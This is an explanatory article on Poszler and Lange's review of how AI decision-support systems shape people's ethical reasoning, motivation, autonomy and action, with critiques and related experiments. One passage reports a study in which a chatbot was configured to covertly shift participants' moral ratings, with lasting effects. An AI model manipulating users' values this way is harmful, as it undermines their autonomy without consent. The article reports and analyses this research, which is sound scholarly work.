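# Franziska Poszler on how AI decision-support systems affect human ethical decision-making

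## The question and how the 2024 review studied it

Franziska Poszler is an AI ethicist who studies how decision-support software affects people's moral decisions. Poszler is a postdoctoral researcher in the philosophy of media and technology at the University of Vienna, according to the university's staff profile, *Franziska Poszler*. Poszler previously did doctoral and postdoctoral work at the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and has degrees in business administration, organisational behaviour and philosophy. For the doctorate, Poszler (2024) examined in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* how engineers can build ethical principles into autonomous machines, using self-driving vehicles as the example.

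Poszler's work on decision support examines how machines influence people. Its main product is a systematic review, a survey of literature that follows a fixed and published search procedure. She wrote it with Benjamin Lange, a moral philosopher who leads a research group on the ethics of AI at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. IEAI's *UTEM* (2024) lists the review among the results of a wider project on how people and technology distort one another. In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans’ ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) ask how such systems can hinder or help people's ethical decision-making, and through what mechanisms. They answer with nine propositions, which they call "takeaways".

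### The ideas behind the question

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information, analysis or advice for a decision that has no routine solution. Older systems mostly passed on experts' rules, such as "if you see this, do that". Poszler and Lange study a wide variety of systems that use AI techniques. One helps a soldier judge whether to strike a target, another helps hospital staff share out scarce treatment, and artificial moral advisors give people moral advice on their private affairs. Some systems only inform the user, while others take over the decision completely.

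Much of the literature is about whether this software could serve as moral enhancement, meaning an intervention that improves a person's moral motives, understanding or conduct. Philosophers used to discuss the idea mainly in connection with drugs and other biomedical interventions. One of these qualities can improve without the others. For example, a person who obeys a good advisor may do the right thing more often without better understanding why it is right.

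Judging whether a system helps or harms ethical decision-making requires an account of how people make ethical decisions. The standard account comes from the psychologist James Rest, who in 1986 divided the process into four steps: awareness, reasoning, intent and behaviour. Suppose a shopper comes home and finds that the cashier gave back ten euros too much. Awareness is recognising that this is a moral matter and not just luck, since the cashier may have to make up the shortfall. Reasoning is weighing the cashier's loss against the inconvenience of going back, and perhaps recalling a principle about keeping what belongs to someone else. Intent is deciding to put honesty ahead of convenience, and behaviour is going back to the shop to return the money. The process can fail at any step. For example, a shopper may never count the change, or may know the money should be returned but stay at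 home.

The scheme is useful here because software could intervene at each step, for example with a reminder at the first or a list of considerations at the second. Poszler and Lange arrange the effects on individual users roughly along this sequence. Most models of ethical decision-making build on Rest's, according to *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*. *Psychometric validation of the Chinese version of the ethical decision-making competence scale* reports that nursing students' answers to a questionnaire fell into four groups that match Rest's steps, which is some evidence that the steps are distinct. However, the scores for motivation and action correlated at 0.726, so they share about half of their variation. A pattern in questionnaire answers also cannot show that the steps happen in Rest's order, or that the reasoning in the middle affects what people do.

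The main rival view on that last point comes from Haidt (2001), who puts intuition first in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* notes that no theory of how individuals make moral decisions has won universal acceptance. Haidt's article opens with a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Most people condemn them at once and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, try another reason, and often end by saying that they can't explain it but know it is wrong. Haidt argues that a quick, automatic intuition produces the verdict, and that people then reason more like a lawyer building a case than a judge searching for the truth. In an earlier study by Haidt, Koller and Dias, Americans and Brazilians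 judged acts that were offensive but harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog. How much watching the act would bother them predicted their judgments better than their claims about harm did.

Haidt offered this as a plausible alternative to Rest's kind of model and said it was not an established fact. Much of the direct evidence concerned taboos, which provoke strong feelings, so it may apply less to a hospital committee that has a morning to think. Haidt's claim was also purely descriptive, and he acknowledged in the article that people often do badly by following their intuitions.

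How much decision-support software can influence moral judgments depends on which view is closer to the truth. If reasoning produces these judgments, software that supplies facts and probing questions acts on their cause. If intuition produces them, the software mostly comes into play after the judgment is made and may only help people defend it. Haidt did allow that one person's arguments can shift another person's intuitions. A chatbot that answers back might conceivably do the same, though his 2001 model covered only people. Poszler and Lange do not choose between the two views. They draw on Rest to explain effects on deliberation and on Haidt to explain effects on motivation. That is reasonable in a survey of other people's views, but it makes it harder to say what finding would count against the resulting framework.

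Automation bias, a concept from psychology that recurs throughout the literature, is the tendency to accept an automated system's judgment as final and as better than one's own. For example, a nurse might act on an on-screen warning despite seeing that the patient is recovering. Poszler and Lange group automation bias with intuition and weakness of will as factors that influence decisions without conscious reasoning. It matters for moral advice because a user who simply defers to the system has not weighed its advice, so the system changes the decision without changing the user's understanding.

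### From 1,731 search hits to nine propositions

On 12 January 2024, Poszler and Lange searched Scopus and Web of Science, which cover most academic fields, and IEEE Xplore, which covers engineering and computing. They searched for publications containing at least one of 17 moral terms, such as "moral reasoning" and "moral advice", and at least one of 16 technical terms, such as "algorithm" and "virtual assistant". Publications had to be in English and to have appeared by 31 December 2023, with no earliest date. Journal articles, book chapters and conference papers were all eligible.

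A keyword search of Scopus (1,171 results), Web of Science (493) and IEEE Xplore (67) returned 1,731 results, or 1,211 without duplicates. Poszler and Lange ruled out 1,099 of these from their titles and abstracts and could not obtain three of the remaining 112. They read the other 109 in full and kept 34. Of the 75 they dropped, 21 dealt with how to build ethics into machines, another 21 had nothing concrete about the influence on people's decisions, and 19 did not concretely discuss decision-support systems. They then followed citations backwards through reference lists and forwards through Google Scholar, which added 11 publications for a total of 45. About a quarter of the final set therefore came from outside the keyword search. This suggests that the search terms or the databases missed a fair amount, and there may well be more publications that neither method found.

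Poszler and Lange then coded the publications, which means they attached short labels to passages of text. They used the Gioia method, a procedure from organisation studies in which the first labels stay close to the wording of each publication. The researcher then groups similar labels into themes, and the themes under broad headings, of which this review has five. For example, a passage might warn that people who hand moral decisions to software will get too little practice. The researchers give it a label about insufficient practice, and group that label under the theme of moral deskilling (the loss of skill at making moral decisions), which they place under long-term effects on society. The other four headings cover the theories that scholars rely on, the sources of a system's influence, the methods by which it guides users, and its immediate effects on them.

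Because the sorted list does not show what leads to what, Poszler and Lange finally turned it into a model, a diagram that links the sources of influence to types of system and the types of system to effects. The model mainly contrasts systems that guide a user's own reasoning with systems that steer the user toward an answer. Nine propositions state the links. Most give only whether an effect grows or shrinks from the first type of system to the second, and none gives the size of the change. The themes come from the 45 publications, but many of the links are Poszler and Lange's own inferences, which they support with theories such as Rest's and rightly present as "proposed interrelations".

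According to the article's contribution statement, Poszler was responsible for the conception, method and formal analysis, while Lange handled validation and reviewed and edited the text. The coding therefore seems to have been mainly Poszler's work. The two discussed the codes and the model repeatedly with each other and with colleagues, and they presented a preliminary version at a conference in 2023. But they don't report how often a second person coding independently would have assigned the same labels.

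### What such a review can establish

Only five of the 45 publications were empirical, all from 2020 or later. In the rest, philosophers and others reason about what such systems would do to people, in many cases about systems that nobody had built. A count of a dozen publications for a theme therefore means that a dozen made or discussed the argument, not that anyone observed the effect. Poszler and Lange call the lack of empirical evidence an important limitation and offer their propositions for others to test in longitudinal studies or expert interviews. Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, would suit a claim about the slow loss of a skill very well, but expert interviews would mostly add more opinion.

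Four philosophers (Michał Klincewicz, Francisco Lara, Elke Schwarz and Shannon Vallor) wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 45 publications. This is not improper, since the field is small and they helped build it, but it means that a theme can look widely shared when it comes from a few people who have written about it several times.

Poszler and Lange describe their coding as inductive, meaning that they set no codes in advance and drew the themes from the texts. But their search string already included "moral deskilling", "moral progress" and a truncated form of "moral responsibility", and the three long-term effects they report are moral deskilling, restricted moral progress and gaps in moral responsibility. The search was bound to find publications on these subjects. The coding could still show how scholars think each effect comes about, which is most of its value, but it can't show that these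 three are the most important long-term effects, because the search was much less likely to pick up an effect that goes by another name.

Poszler and Lange deliberately set aside differences between users and between situations to look closely at the influence itself, so each proposition covers weapons, hospital software and chatbots alike. They mention that a user's experience with ethical decisions might matter, which is plausible, since a senior doctor and a first-year student may do very different things with the same advice. The review also excludes games and virtual environments that train people's moral judgment in advance, because its subject is help at the moment of decision. This seems a pity, because claims about lost practice depend partly on how practice works, which research on training tools has measured. Poszler and Lange themselves cite a 2022 video game study by Zarglayoun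 and colleagues, in which messages of social reinforcement led to higher levels of moral reasoning.

The appendix also has a small discrepancy. Its table of publications by discipline adds up to 40, but the text beneath it gives a total of 45. The table lists three publications in the arts and humanities and two in the social sciences, while the text lists seven and three. The table is most likely left over from an earlier draft. The reference list marks all 45 publications, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the propositions.

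The article grew out of Poszler's bachelor's thesis, presumably the one for the philosophy degree that, according to TUM's *Franziska Poszler*, ran until August 2022. The journal received the manuscript on 15 September 2022, about two and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It received the revised version in February 2024 and accepted it in April. Poszler and Lange updated their search in the interval, and 12 of the 45 publications date from 2023, including an experiment on moral advice from ChatGPT. The other 33 appeared before 2023, when an artificial moral advisor was usually either a thought experiment or a special-purpose tool with principles chosen beforehand. Most of these scholars had in mind something rather different from a general chatbot that will discuss any moral problem in whatever manner the user asks for.

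## Two kinds of help: guiding the reasoning or recommending an answer

Philosophers who hope software can improve people's moral decisions disagree about how much of each decision to leave to the user. Some want a tool that questions people and lets them reach their own answer. Others want it to recommend whatever best fits the user's values, and still others want it to recommend what is right regardless of those values. Poszler and Lange's main distinction grew out of this disagreement.

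### What the philosophers proposed

Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant in 2020. Lara expanded the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), under the name SocrAI. The user brings a moral problem and a tentative answer, then defends or revises the answer as the assistant questions it. The questions test whether the user has the facts right, uses terms clearly, argues validly and knows what the main ethical theories imply for the issue, but the assistant never supplies the answer.

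Lara's case rests on autonomy as self-determination. People decide autonomously when they have thought about their values, identify with them and have the self-control to act on them. If the advisor broke down, someone who had only followed its advice would presumably go back to deciding as before, while someone who had practised arguing might keep the skill. Lara also sees an advantage for designers. Moral principles often conflict, so a machine that applies them needs some way to rank them, while the requirements of clear terms and valid logic rarely conflict.

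Being guided by questions takes effort. Lara admits that the questioning will often be unpleasant, and that only people who to some extent share Socrates' belief in the examined life will put up with it. They may not be the people who most need the help.

The case for an advisor starts from a more ordinary failing, a lack of information and time. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, imagine someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up. This person already has the right value, so Socratic questions about the environment would be of little use. The advisor would gather the facts, apply the criteria the user has given it and name the option that fits them best. Governments fail in a similar way. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire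 and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. Giubilini and Savulescu attribute this to people's stronger reaction to sudden and unfamiliar dangers.

Giubilini and Savulescu model their advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion and is always consistent. The advisor would come closer to this than any person can, but would take its values from the user. Its advice therefore has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", and the user can always reject it. In an earlier version by Savulescu and Maslen (2015), the user ranks values from a list. Giubilini and Savulescu also imagine ready-made versions, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one, for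 people who know which moral view they hold but not what it requires of them.

Lara objects that users of such an advisor can pick their values without reflection and then only have to accept or decline the result. According to Lara, Savulescu and Maslen themselves conceded that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection. This hardly matters when choosing a bin for the cup, which takes no moral insight, but it matters much more when the hard part is weighing the values themselves.

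Michał Klincewicz thinks neither kind of help goes far enough. In a 2016 article that Poszler and Lange quote, he describes a "moral lag problem", meaning that people are not as moral as they could or should be. If their values are part of the problem, a machine that applies those values passes on the bias. People also tend to keep their deepest values even when they hear good arguments against them. Klincewicz concludes that the machine must also play a "normative" role. It would answer yes or no to a question such as "should I report this to the authorities?", based on a theory such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. Volkman and Gabriels also warn that a user who enters the wrong values may become "more consistently wrong".

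The worry is sound, but the remedy has two problems. Someone has to decide which moral theory is correct, and philosophers don't agree on that. Klincewicz's premise also counts against the proposal, because people who keep their values despite arguments against them will probably ignore a machine that contradicts them. Poszler and Lange make this second point by citing research on motivated cognition, people's tendency to accept information that suits their outlook and attack information that doesn't.

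### How Poszler and Lange sort the proposals

Poszler and Lange sort systems by whether they work toward a decision that fits ethical principles fixed in advance. Process-oriented navigation, of which SocrAI is the main example, leads users through their own reasoning without working toward such a decision. Outcome-oriented navigation works toward one and comes in two kinds. In the participatory kind, the users fix the principles, as with Savulescu and Maslen's list of values. In the heteronomous kind (the word means "under another's law"), the programmers fix them, as Klincewicz's argument requires.

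Lara and Deckers had already drawn much the same three-way division, as Poszler and Lange acknowledge. The review adds a list of features. Informational features supply facts without suggesting what to do, analytical features examine the user's decision, and suggestive features recommend something.

| Features | Process-oriented | Outcome-oriented, participatory | Outcome-oriented, heteronomous |
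|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Background facts and moral theories; warnings that the user is tired or stressed; options with arguments for and against; predictions | Reminders of duties or of an activity's moral value | The same kinds of reminder |
| Analytical | Requests for reasons; checks on facts and logic; likely consequences of the decision | Feedback on whether the decision fits the user's own principles | Feedback on whether it fits principles that the designer treats as universally valid |
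| Suggestive | Only advice on how to carry out a decision the user has already made | A recommendation based on the user's principles | A recommendation based on the designer's principles |

According to Proposition 2, systems influence ethical decisions either through process-oriented navigation, which has neutral features and aims to guide users through a process, or through outcome-oriented navigation, which has directive, value-laden features and aims to bring users to a predetermined result. Most of this is definition, so no experiment could refute it, but the claim that process-oriented features are neutral could turn out to be false.

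### One bed, two patients

Suppose a doctor has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. The older patient has a 5% chance of surviving without the bed and a 35% chance with it. The younger patient's chances are 40% and 90%. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

A process-oriented system would show the doctor these figures and perhaps point out that the doctor has been on duty for 14 hours. If the doctor leaned toward the younger patient, it would ask why. If the doctor cited the patient's youth, the system might ask whether youth matters in itself or only because it improves the odds, and explain how to answer that question under different ethical theories. It would not recommend either patient. Once the doctor had decided, it could suggest how to break the news to the other patient's family.

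With a participatory system, the doctor would have entered principles beforehand. If the first was to save as many lives as possible, the system would recommend giving the bed to the younger patient, because that leads to 0.95 expected survivors, compared with 0.75 if the older patient gets it. If the doctor chose the older patient anyway, the system would point out that the choice was inconsistent with that principle.

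Poszler and Lange's example of a heteronomous system is an allocation tool with the principle "sickest first" built in. It would recommend the older patient, whatever the doctor on duty believed.

A doctor who believed in "sickest first" and entered it into the participatory system would get the same recommendation as from the heteronomous one. The two systems differ in who chose the principle. In a real hospital, the principle might also come from the management or a professional body, which is neither the user nor the programmer. There is a decent case for this arrangement, since a patient's chances should not depend on which doctor is working that night. Doctors follow rules made by others all the time, often for good reasons, so "heteronomous" need not be a criticism.

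Someone would still have to turn the rule into code. The first essay in Poszler's dissertation examines whether and how to do that, drawing on interviews with experts in philosophy, AI and the cognitive sciences. It covers arguments for and against both this kind of formalised ethics and artificial moral agents, including machines that support people's ethical decisions. It also gathers recommendations for companies and industry governance.

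The example also illustrates proposition 1, that a system's influence can come from both its human creators and the technology itself, and that each affects how much influence the other has. Creators choose the features and may use biased training data or build in their employer's commercial interests. Poszler and Lange count users among the creators when users set the criteria. The technology's influence comes from properties such as speed, reliability and opacity. If the allocation tool is so complex that the doctor cannot reconstruct why it favours one patient, the doctor can only trust it or ignore it, so a recommendation that its makers meant as advice may work more like an order.

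The proposition is hard to disagree with as it stands. The two sources overlap, since opacity is partly a result of what the makers chose to build. The distinction is more useful for general chatbots. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, observes that their advice typically emerges from huge amounts of training data and from human feedback, and that it varies a lot with the wording of the request. (Benjamin H. Lang is a philosopher at Oxford, not the Benjamin Lange who co-wrote the review.) If a chatbot favours the younger patient or the older one depending on how the doctor phrases the question, probably nobody intended that.

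### Whether guidance can be neutral

Poszler and Lange report that scholars disagree about whether decision-support systems are neutral. Some describe them as free of emotion and personal bias, and others say they reflect the biases of the people who made them. Poszler and Lange nevertheless call process-oriented features neutral in Proposition 2, and the example of the intensive-care bed shows why this is doubtful. If the screen shows only the risk of dying without the bed, the older patient's need looks greater, because the risk is 95% for the older patient and 60% for the younger. If it shows only how much the bed would improve each patient's chances, the younger patient seems the better choice, because the improvement is 50 percentage points for the younger patient and 30 for the older. Both displays are accurate and neither recommends anything. A designer could show both, but would still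 have to decide whether to include the patients' ages, how many children they have, and whether they brought the illness on themselves.

Giubilini and Savulescu saw this problem. Firth's ideal observer knows all the facts, so it doesn't need a view about which ones matter morally. A working system has to select facts, so it needs a criterion of moral relevance, which their advisor gets from the user. A process-oriented system has no such criterion from the user, so its designers or training data largely determine the selection. It is therefore odd that Poszler and Lange liken process-oriented systems to an ideal observer, especially since the advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu modelled on Firth's observer is outcome-oriented.

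Some of the review's examples of process-oriented features are not obviously neutral either. One is a display in Honda's hybrid cars that gives drivers feedback on their energy use, which makes sense only if saving energy is worth a driver's attention. Another is the question "Would you like to see your decision reported in the newspaper?", which is meant to make people think again if the public would disapprove. Public disapproval is often a good reason to reconsider, but a doctor who makes a correct but unpopular decision would not want it reported either.

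Lara has a good reply to one part of this objection, the charge that the questions carry a hidden moral doctrine. SocrAI is openly committed to procedural values such as accuracy, clarity and sound argument, and is neutral only about substantive ones, meaning views about what is good or right. Lara also counts empathy as procedural, but only in the sense of imagining what another person thinks and feels, without any call to help. The reply is less effective against the concern that choosing which questions to ask can influence the decision. An assistant could follow all of Lara's rules and still change who gets the bed by asking the doctor to imagine the younger patient's point of view but not the older patient's.

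For a similar reason, Lang doubts that a Socratic AI could be completely open about values, since something has to determine which questions it asks. The procedural values are not universal either. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their tool for moral discussion assumes a liberal ideal of individual autonomy and open debate, and that it may be counterproductive where people see disagreement or moral authority differently.

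"Neutral" is therefore too strong a word, but a weaker version of the proposition still holds. A process-oriented system does not aim at a particular answer, and a user who notices a gap can ask for the missing facts. Researchers could measure how far a given system falls short of neutrality by presenting many doctors with the same two patients, varying the charts or the questions, and checking whether the decisions change.

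### One chatbot, both kinds of help

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, draw a related distinction that depends partly on the user. Someone can learn that it is raining by taking a friend's word for it, or by looking out of the window when the friend points. Landes and colleagues call advisors that users are meant to obey "authority machines" and those that help users see for themselves "inspiration machines". They prefer inspiration machines, and think the Socratic assistant is the best candidate, because someone who understands why something is wrong can handle new cases that someone who has only been told it is wrong often can't.

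Whether a reply guides the user's reasoning or recommends an answer depends less on its grammar than on whether the user treats it as settled or as something to think about. Landes and colleagues point out that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction, yet Poszler and Lange list a very similar question, "Are you sure we should be doing this?", among the process-oriented features. Even Lara and Deckers's sample questions for their assistant include one that states a verdict, "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" A statement that eating steak is right because it gives the most pleasure, on the other hand, may lead a user to wonder whether pleasure is a good enough reason. Landes and colleagues argue that design can influence how users treat a reply, which seems likely, but they don't test how users respond.

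They also claim, too strongly, that advisors based on the user's values do not push people to question those values. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a utilitarian whose advisor recommends giving half of their income to charity. The user might come to accept a duty to give a third, or might decide that utilitarianism asks too much and drop it. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor could also question users to find out what they value, and suggest values they had not considered. It would include "moral filters", set with the help of experts, to prevent it from recommending things like killing or stealing. This one proposal therefore combines a recommendation based on the user's principles, limits set by other people, and prompts to reflect, which Poszler and Lange's scheme would put in three different columns.

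More recent proposals deliberately combine the two methods. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Voinea and colleagues object that earlier advisors, including Giubilini and Savulescu's own, do not account for the fact that people's values often change and that people may be unable to state them. They suggest adapting a language model to one person's views and past decisions to help that person notice what they actually value.

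Lang imagines an advisor that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host is serving. The advisor mentions the user's wish to give up meat, and the user replies that they no longer care about that. The advisor may have misunderstood the user, or the user may have had a real change of heart or may be making excuses. If the advisor always sticks to the old values, it will ignore real changes, but always giving way would indulge every weakness.

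Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user must give each other reasons. The advisor prompts the user to explain what has changed, and a sudden, large change requires a fuller explanation than a small one. This resembles participatory navigation because the standard comes from the user, and process-oriented navigation because it is open to revision throughout the conversation. The proposal seems sensible, but it gives software a role in judging whether people are sincere about their own values. Lang recognises the danger that users will believe what the advisor tells them about themselves and then change their behaviour to match.

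Co-reasoning is only a proposal, but CONSIDER, a tool built by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, is a working prototype for disagreements over topics like abortion and war. It first asks users what they believe, why, and how strongly, and has them confirm a summary. One AI agent then writes a profile of someone with an opposing view, and another argues with the user from that profile. Fixing the profile beforehand is meant to stop the second agent from gradually coming to agree with the user. At the end, the user gets an analysis of where the two sides agreed and differed.

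CONSIDER's opening stage is process-oriented. The argument that follows is harder to classify. The software defends values that were fixed in advance and that the user rejects, which appears heteronomous, but its purpose is to help users understand both their own position and the opposing one. The exercise can succeed even if the user's opinion doesn't change. Poszler and Lange's scheme pairs value-laden content with an attempt to steer the decision, whereas CONSIDER presents such content without that aim. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and discussed its risks, including that the AI's opposing views may come from a narrow range of moral outlooks. It is still unknown whether CONSIDER helps anyone understand a disagreement better.

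Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also suggest that general-purpose assistants could switch into a more structured mode when a conversation turns to a contested moral question. Users can already change the kind of help they get. A doctor might ask a chatbot to set out the considerations for each patient, then ask which patient it would choose. The first reply is process-oriented and the second is a recommendation, perhaps based on principles that neither the doctor nor any programmer deliberately selected. The labels therefore fit particular exchanges better than whole systems. This matters for testing the remaining propositions, most of which compare the two types of system. An experiment that gave one group a Socratic chatbot and another group an advisor would need to record what people asked for, because some of the first group would probably ask for the answer.

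## Effects on the person who decides

Poszler and Lange describe four immediate effects that a decision-support system can have on its user. It can change how well the user reasons about a decision (deliberation), how willing the user is to carry it out (motivation), how closely it matches the user's own principles (autonomy) and whether the user does the right thing (action). They call each effect an "enhancement", although each can also be negative.

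### Deliberation

Deliberation enhancement is an increase in the ability to make ethical decisions by reasoning about them. According to Proposition 3, systems contribute less to it as they move from process-oriented to outcome-oriented navigation. People must notice a moral issue, the first of Rest's steps, before they can reason about it, so a system that points out morally relevant facts can start the reasoning. Questions may then expose a bias, and a list of options may reveal an alternative to what seemed a choice between two evils. A recommendation makes it easier to skip this reasoning. For example, an operator who has only a short time to veto a system's choice can do little more than follow a rule of thumb.

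Some evidence supports the part about facts. In one of the few empirical publications in the review, Ebrahimi and Hassanein (2021) showed users of a data analytics tool the demographic details of the people in the data. Poszler and Lange report that this made users more likely to recognise a moral issue. But a tool that recommends an answer could show the same details, so the experiment supports the mechanism but not the comparison between the two types.

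More experiments have looked at recommendations. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports one of them. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They showed each participant one of these answers and then asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can push a stranger off a bridge to stop it. In the bridge version, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for the sacrifice, and 25% after reading one against. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. These people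 had evidently paid attention, so the effect on everyone who saw the advice may have been smaller.

This early result shows that the advice influenced people, but not whether they had weighed the arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this by removing the arguments from some of the answers. Among 1,269 people who judged the bridge case, the recommendation alone was just as effective. Without arguments, 77% approved of pushing when ChatGPT recommended it and 23% when ChatGPT recommended against it. With arguments, the figures were 70% and 27%. The researchers suggest that a dilemma is distressing and that people welcome any way out, finding reasons afterwards, much as Haidt described.

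Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found something similar with everyday choices. Landes also co-wrote the earlier paper on authority machines. In one scenario, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would fetch $300 online. In the third experiment, 663 people in Britain gave an answer, read advice to take the selfish option, and answered again on a 100-point scale. Advice with sensible reasons or no reasons moved answers about 8 points on average toward the selfish option, with no significant difference between the two. Advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved answers about 7 points the other way. People apparently checked the advice for obvious nonsense and otherwise went along with it.

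Both experiments fit Proposition 3, since people who weigh reasons should respond more to good ones than to none. However, the reasons added little to what was already obvious from the dilemma, such as five lives being more than one or $300 being more than $200. An argument with a new fact, for example that the uncle needed the laptop for a new job, might have made a difference. Neither experiment included a chatbot that only asked questions, which the comparison also requires.

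### Motivation

Motivation enhancement is a greater willingness to carry out a decision one has already made. Poszler and Lange describe two ways a system can affect this willingness. It can make users feel closer to the people their decision affects. Ebrahimi and Hassanein found that details or pictures of these people raised users' moral motivation, and Lara and Deckers hope that virtual reality could do the same when those people are far away. A system can also change whether users feel that the decision is their own. If they do, they may be proud to follow through with it, but if they think the machine is in charge, they may feel that it's no longer their concern.

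Poszler and Lange doubt that the type of system matters much for users' motivation, although users of process-oriented systems do more of the work and so ought to feel more ownership. In Proposition 5, they suggest that motivation depends less on the type than on properties of the system that appeal to users' emotions, such as immersiveness.

They cite the 2023 trolley experiment as evidence that people can also feel that a recommended decision is their own. When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without advice, 80% said yes. Yet the judgments they said they would have made differed according to the advice they had read. Participants seem to have adopted ChatGPT's view and believed they had held it all along. But they only made judgments and didn't have to act on them, so the experiment provides little evidence about willingness to act.

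Ebrahimi and Hassanein's result doesn't quite fit Proposition 5. Their experiment changed the information the system gave users, by adding background details about the people affected, and not how immersive the system was. The review lists information as a process-oriented feature. The proposition may still be right, because a system of either type could display a photograph. Stronger emotion isn't always an advantage, though, and an immersive system might just make people keener to carry out a bad decision. Poszler and Lange mention Biggar's (2023) argument that military operators at a safe distance are less subject to fear and anger, and can therefore use their practical judgment.

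### Autonomy and the "snapshot" objection

Autonomy enhancement is an improvement in a person's ability to decide in line with their own ethical principles. Poszler and Lange expect process-oriented systems to enhance autonomy by asking users to examine their values until their general principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together. According to Proposition 6, systems contribute less to autonomy as they move toward outcome-oriented navigation. This is easy to accept when programmers choose the principles, but less so for participatory systems, where users supply them.

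Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor seems to serve autonomy in this sense, because it would help people act on values they already hold. But Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) argue in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that the advisor would have only "a transient and noisy snapshot" of the user's values. The snapshot is transient because values change, sometimes quickly, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. It is noisy because moral judgments depend on how a situation is framed and which options are available. People are never free of such influences, so they could never enter their "true" values. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as a useful part of human thinking, which an advisor with fixed settings would treat as a fault. Poszler and Lange rely on this objection when they apply Proposition 6 to participatory systems.

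The account of human values is plausible, but it counts against unaided decisions too, because if no moment is free of bias, the moment of decision isn't either. A doctor who decides alone at four in the morning also acts on a snapshot of their values, perhaps a worse one than they could have written down on a quiet afternoon. People often want their calmer judgment to prevail. Someone who has resolved not to answer angry emails at night would probably welcome a reminder, even one they wrote a month earlier. The objection is stronger against an advisor that never checks whether its settings still apply, which is the problem Lang's co-reasoning addresses.

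Liu and colleagues also say that users keep full power to accept, reject or ignore the advice. They compare the user to a young man in Sartre's example who must choose between going to war and looking after his mother. If he asks a priest, he already has some idea of what the priest will say, so he partly chooses the answer when he chooses the advisor. This is a good point, but it makes it harder to see why a person who chose both the advisor and its principles would lack autonomy. Users' autonomy depends largely on whether they actually use their power to reject the advice.

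Two experiments suggest that a chatbot can change people's moral views for at least a couple of weeks. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 2026) built two chatbots, one that argued from deontological principles (moral rules that hold even when breaking them would have better results) and one that argued from utilitarian principles. This use of a chatbot is close to heteronomous navigation. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The researchers estimated each person's deontological and utilitarian leanings separately. Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in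 deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested influence that users hadn't asked for. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot set up to change their ratings, and had neutral, non-moral conversations about four others. Forty-seven people returned about two weeks later. For acts they had judged harshly, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 who had judged some acts mildly, the average rating for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

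The size of these shifts should be interpreted with some caution. The chatbot moved high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway when people rate a second time. The control cases could hardly show this tendency because they started near the middle, with an average of 5.4. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude this explanation. Their suggestion that the effect grew over the two weeks has weaker support, because the second and third ratings did not differ significantly. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the manipulation. But people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader. Since the neutral chatbot avoided moral matters, it is also unclear whether any serious moral conversation, even one made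 up only of questions, would have moderated people's views.

Lyu and colleagues' result is relevant to the heteronomous side of Proposition 6, but it also exposes a gap in the definition of autonomy. If a chatbot has changed what people believe, their later decisions match their own principles, so their autonomy is intact by that definition. The definition needs a further condition about how people came to hold those principles. Lara's account of autonomy already has one, because it requires reflection on one's values. Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting change as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments. That may be true, but persistence alone doesn't show that participants had examined the arguments.

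### Action, and whether deference can be ethical

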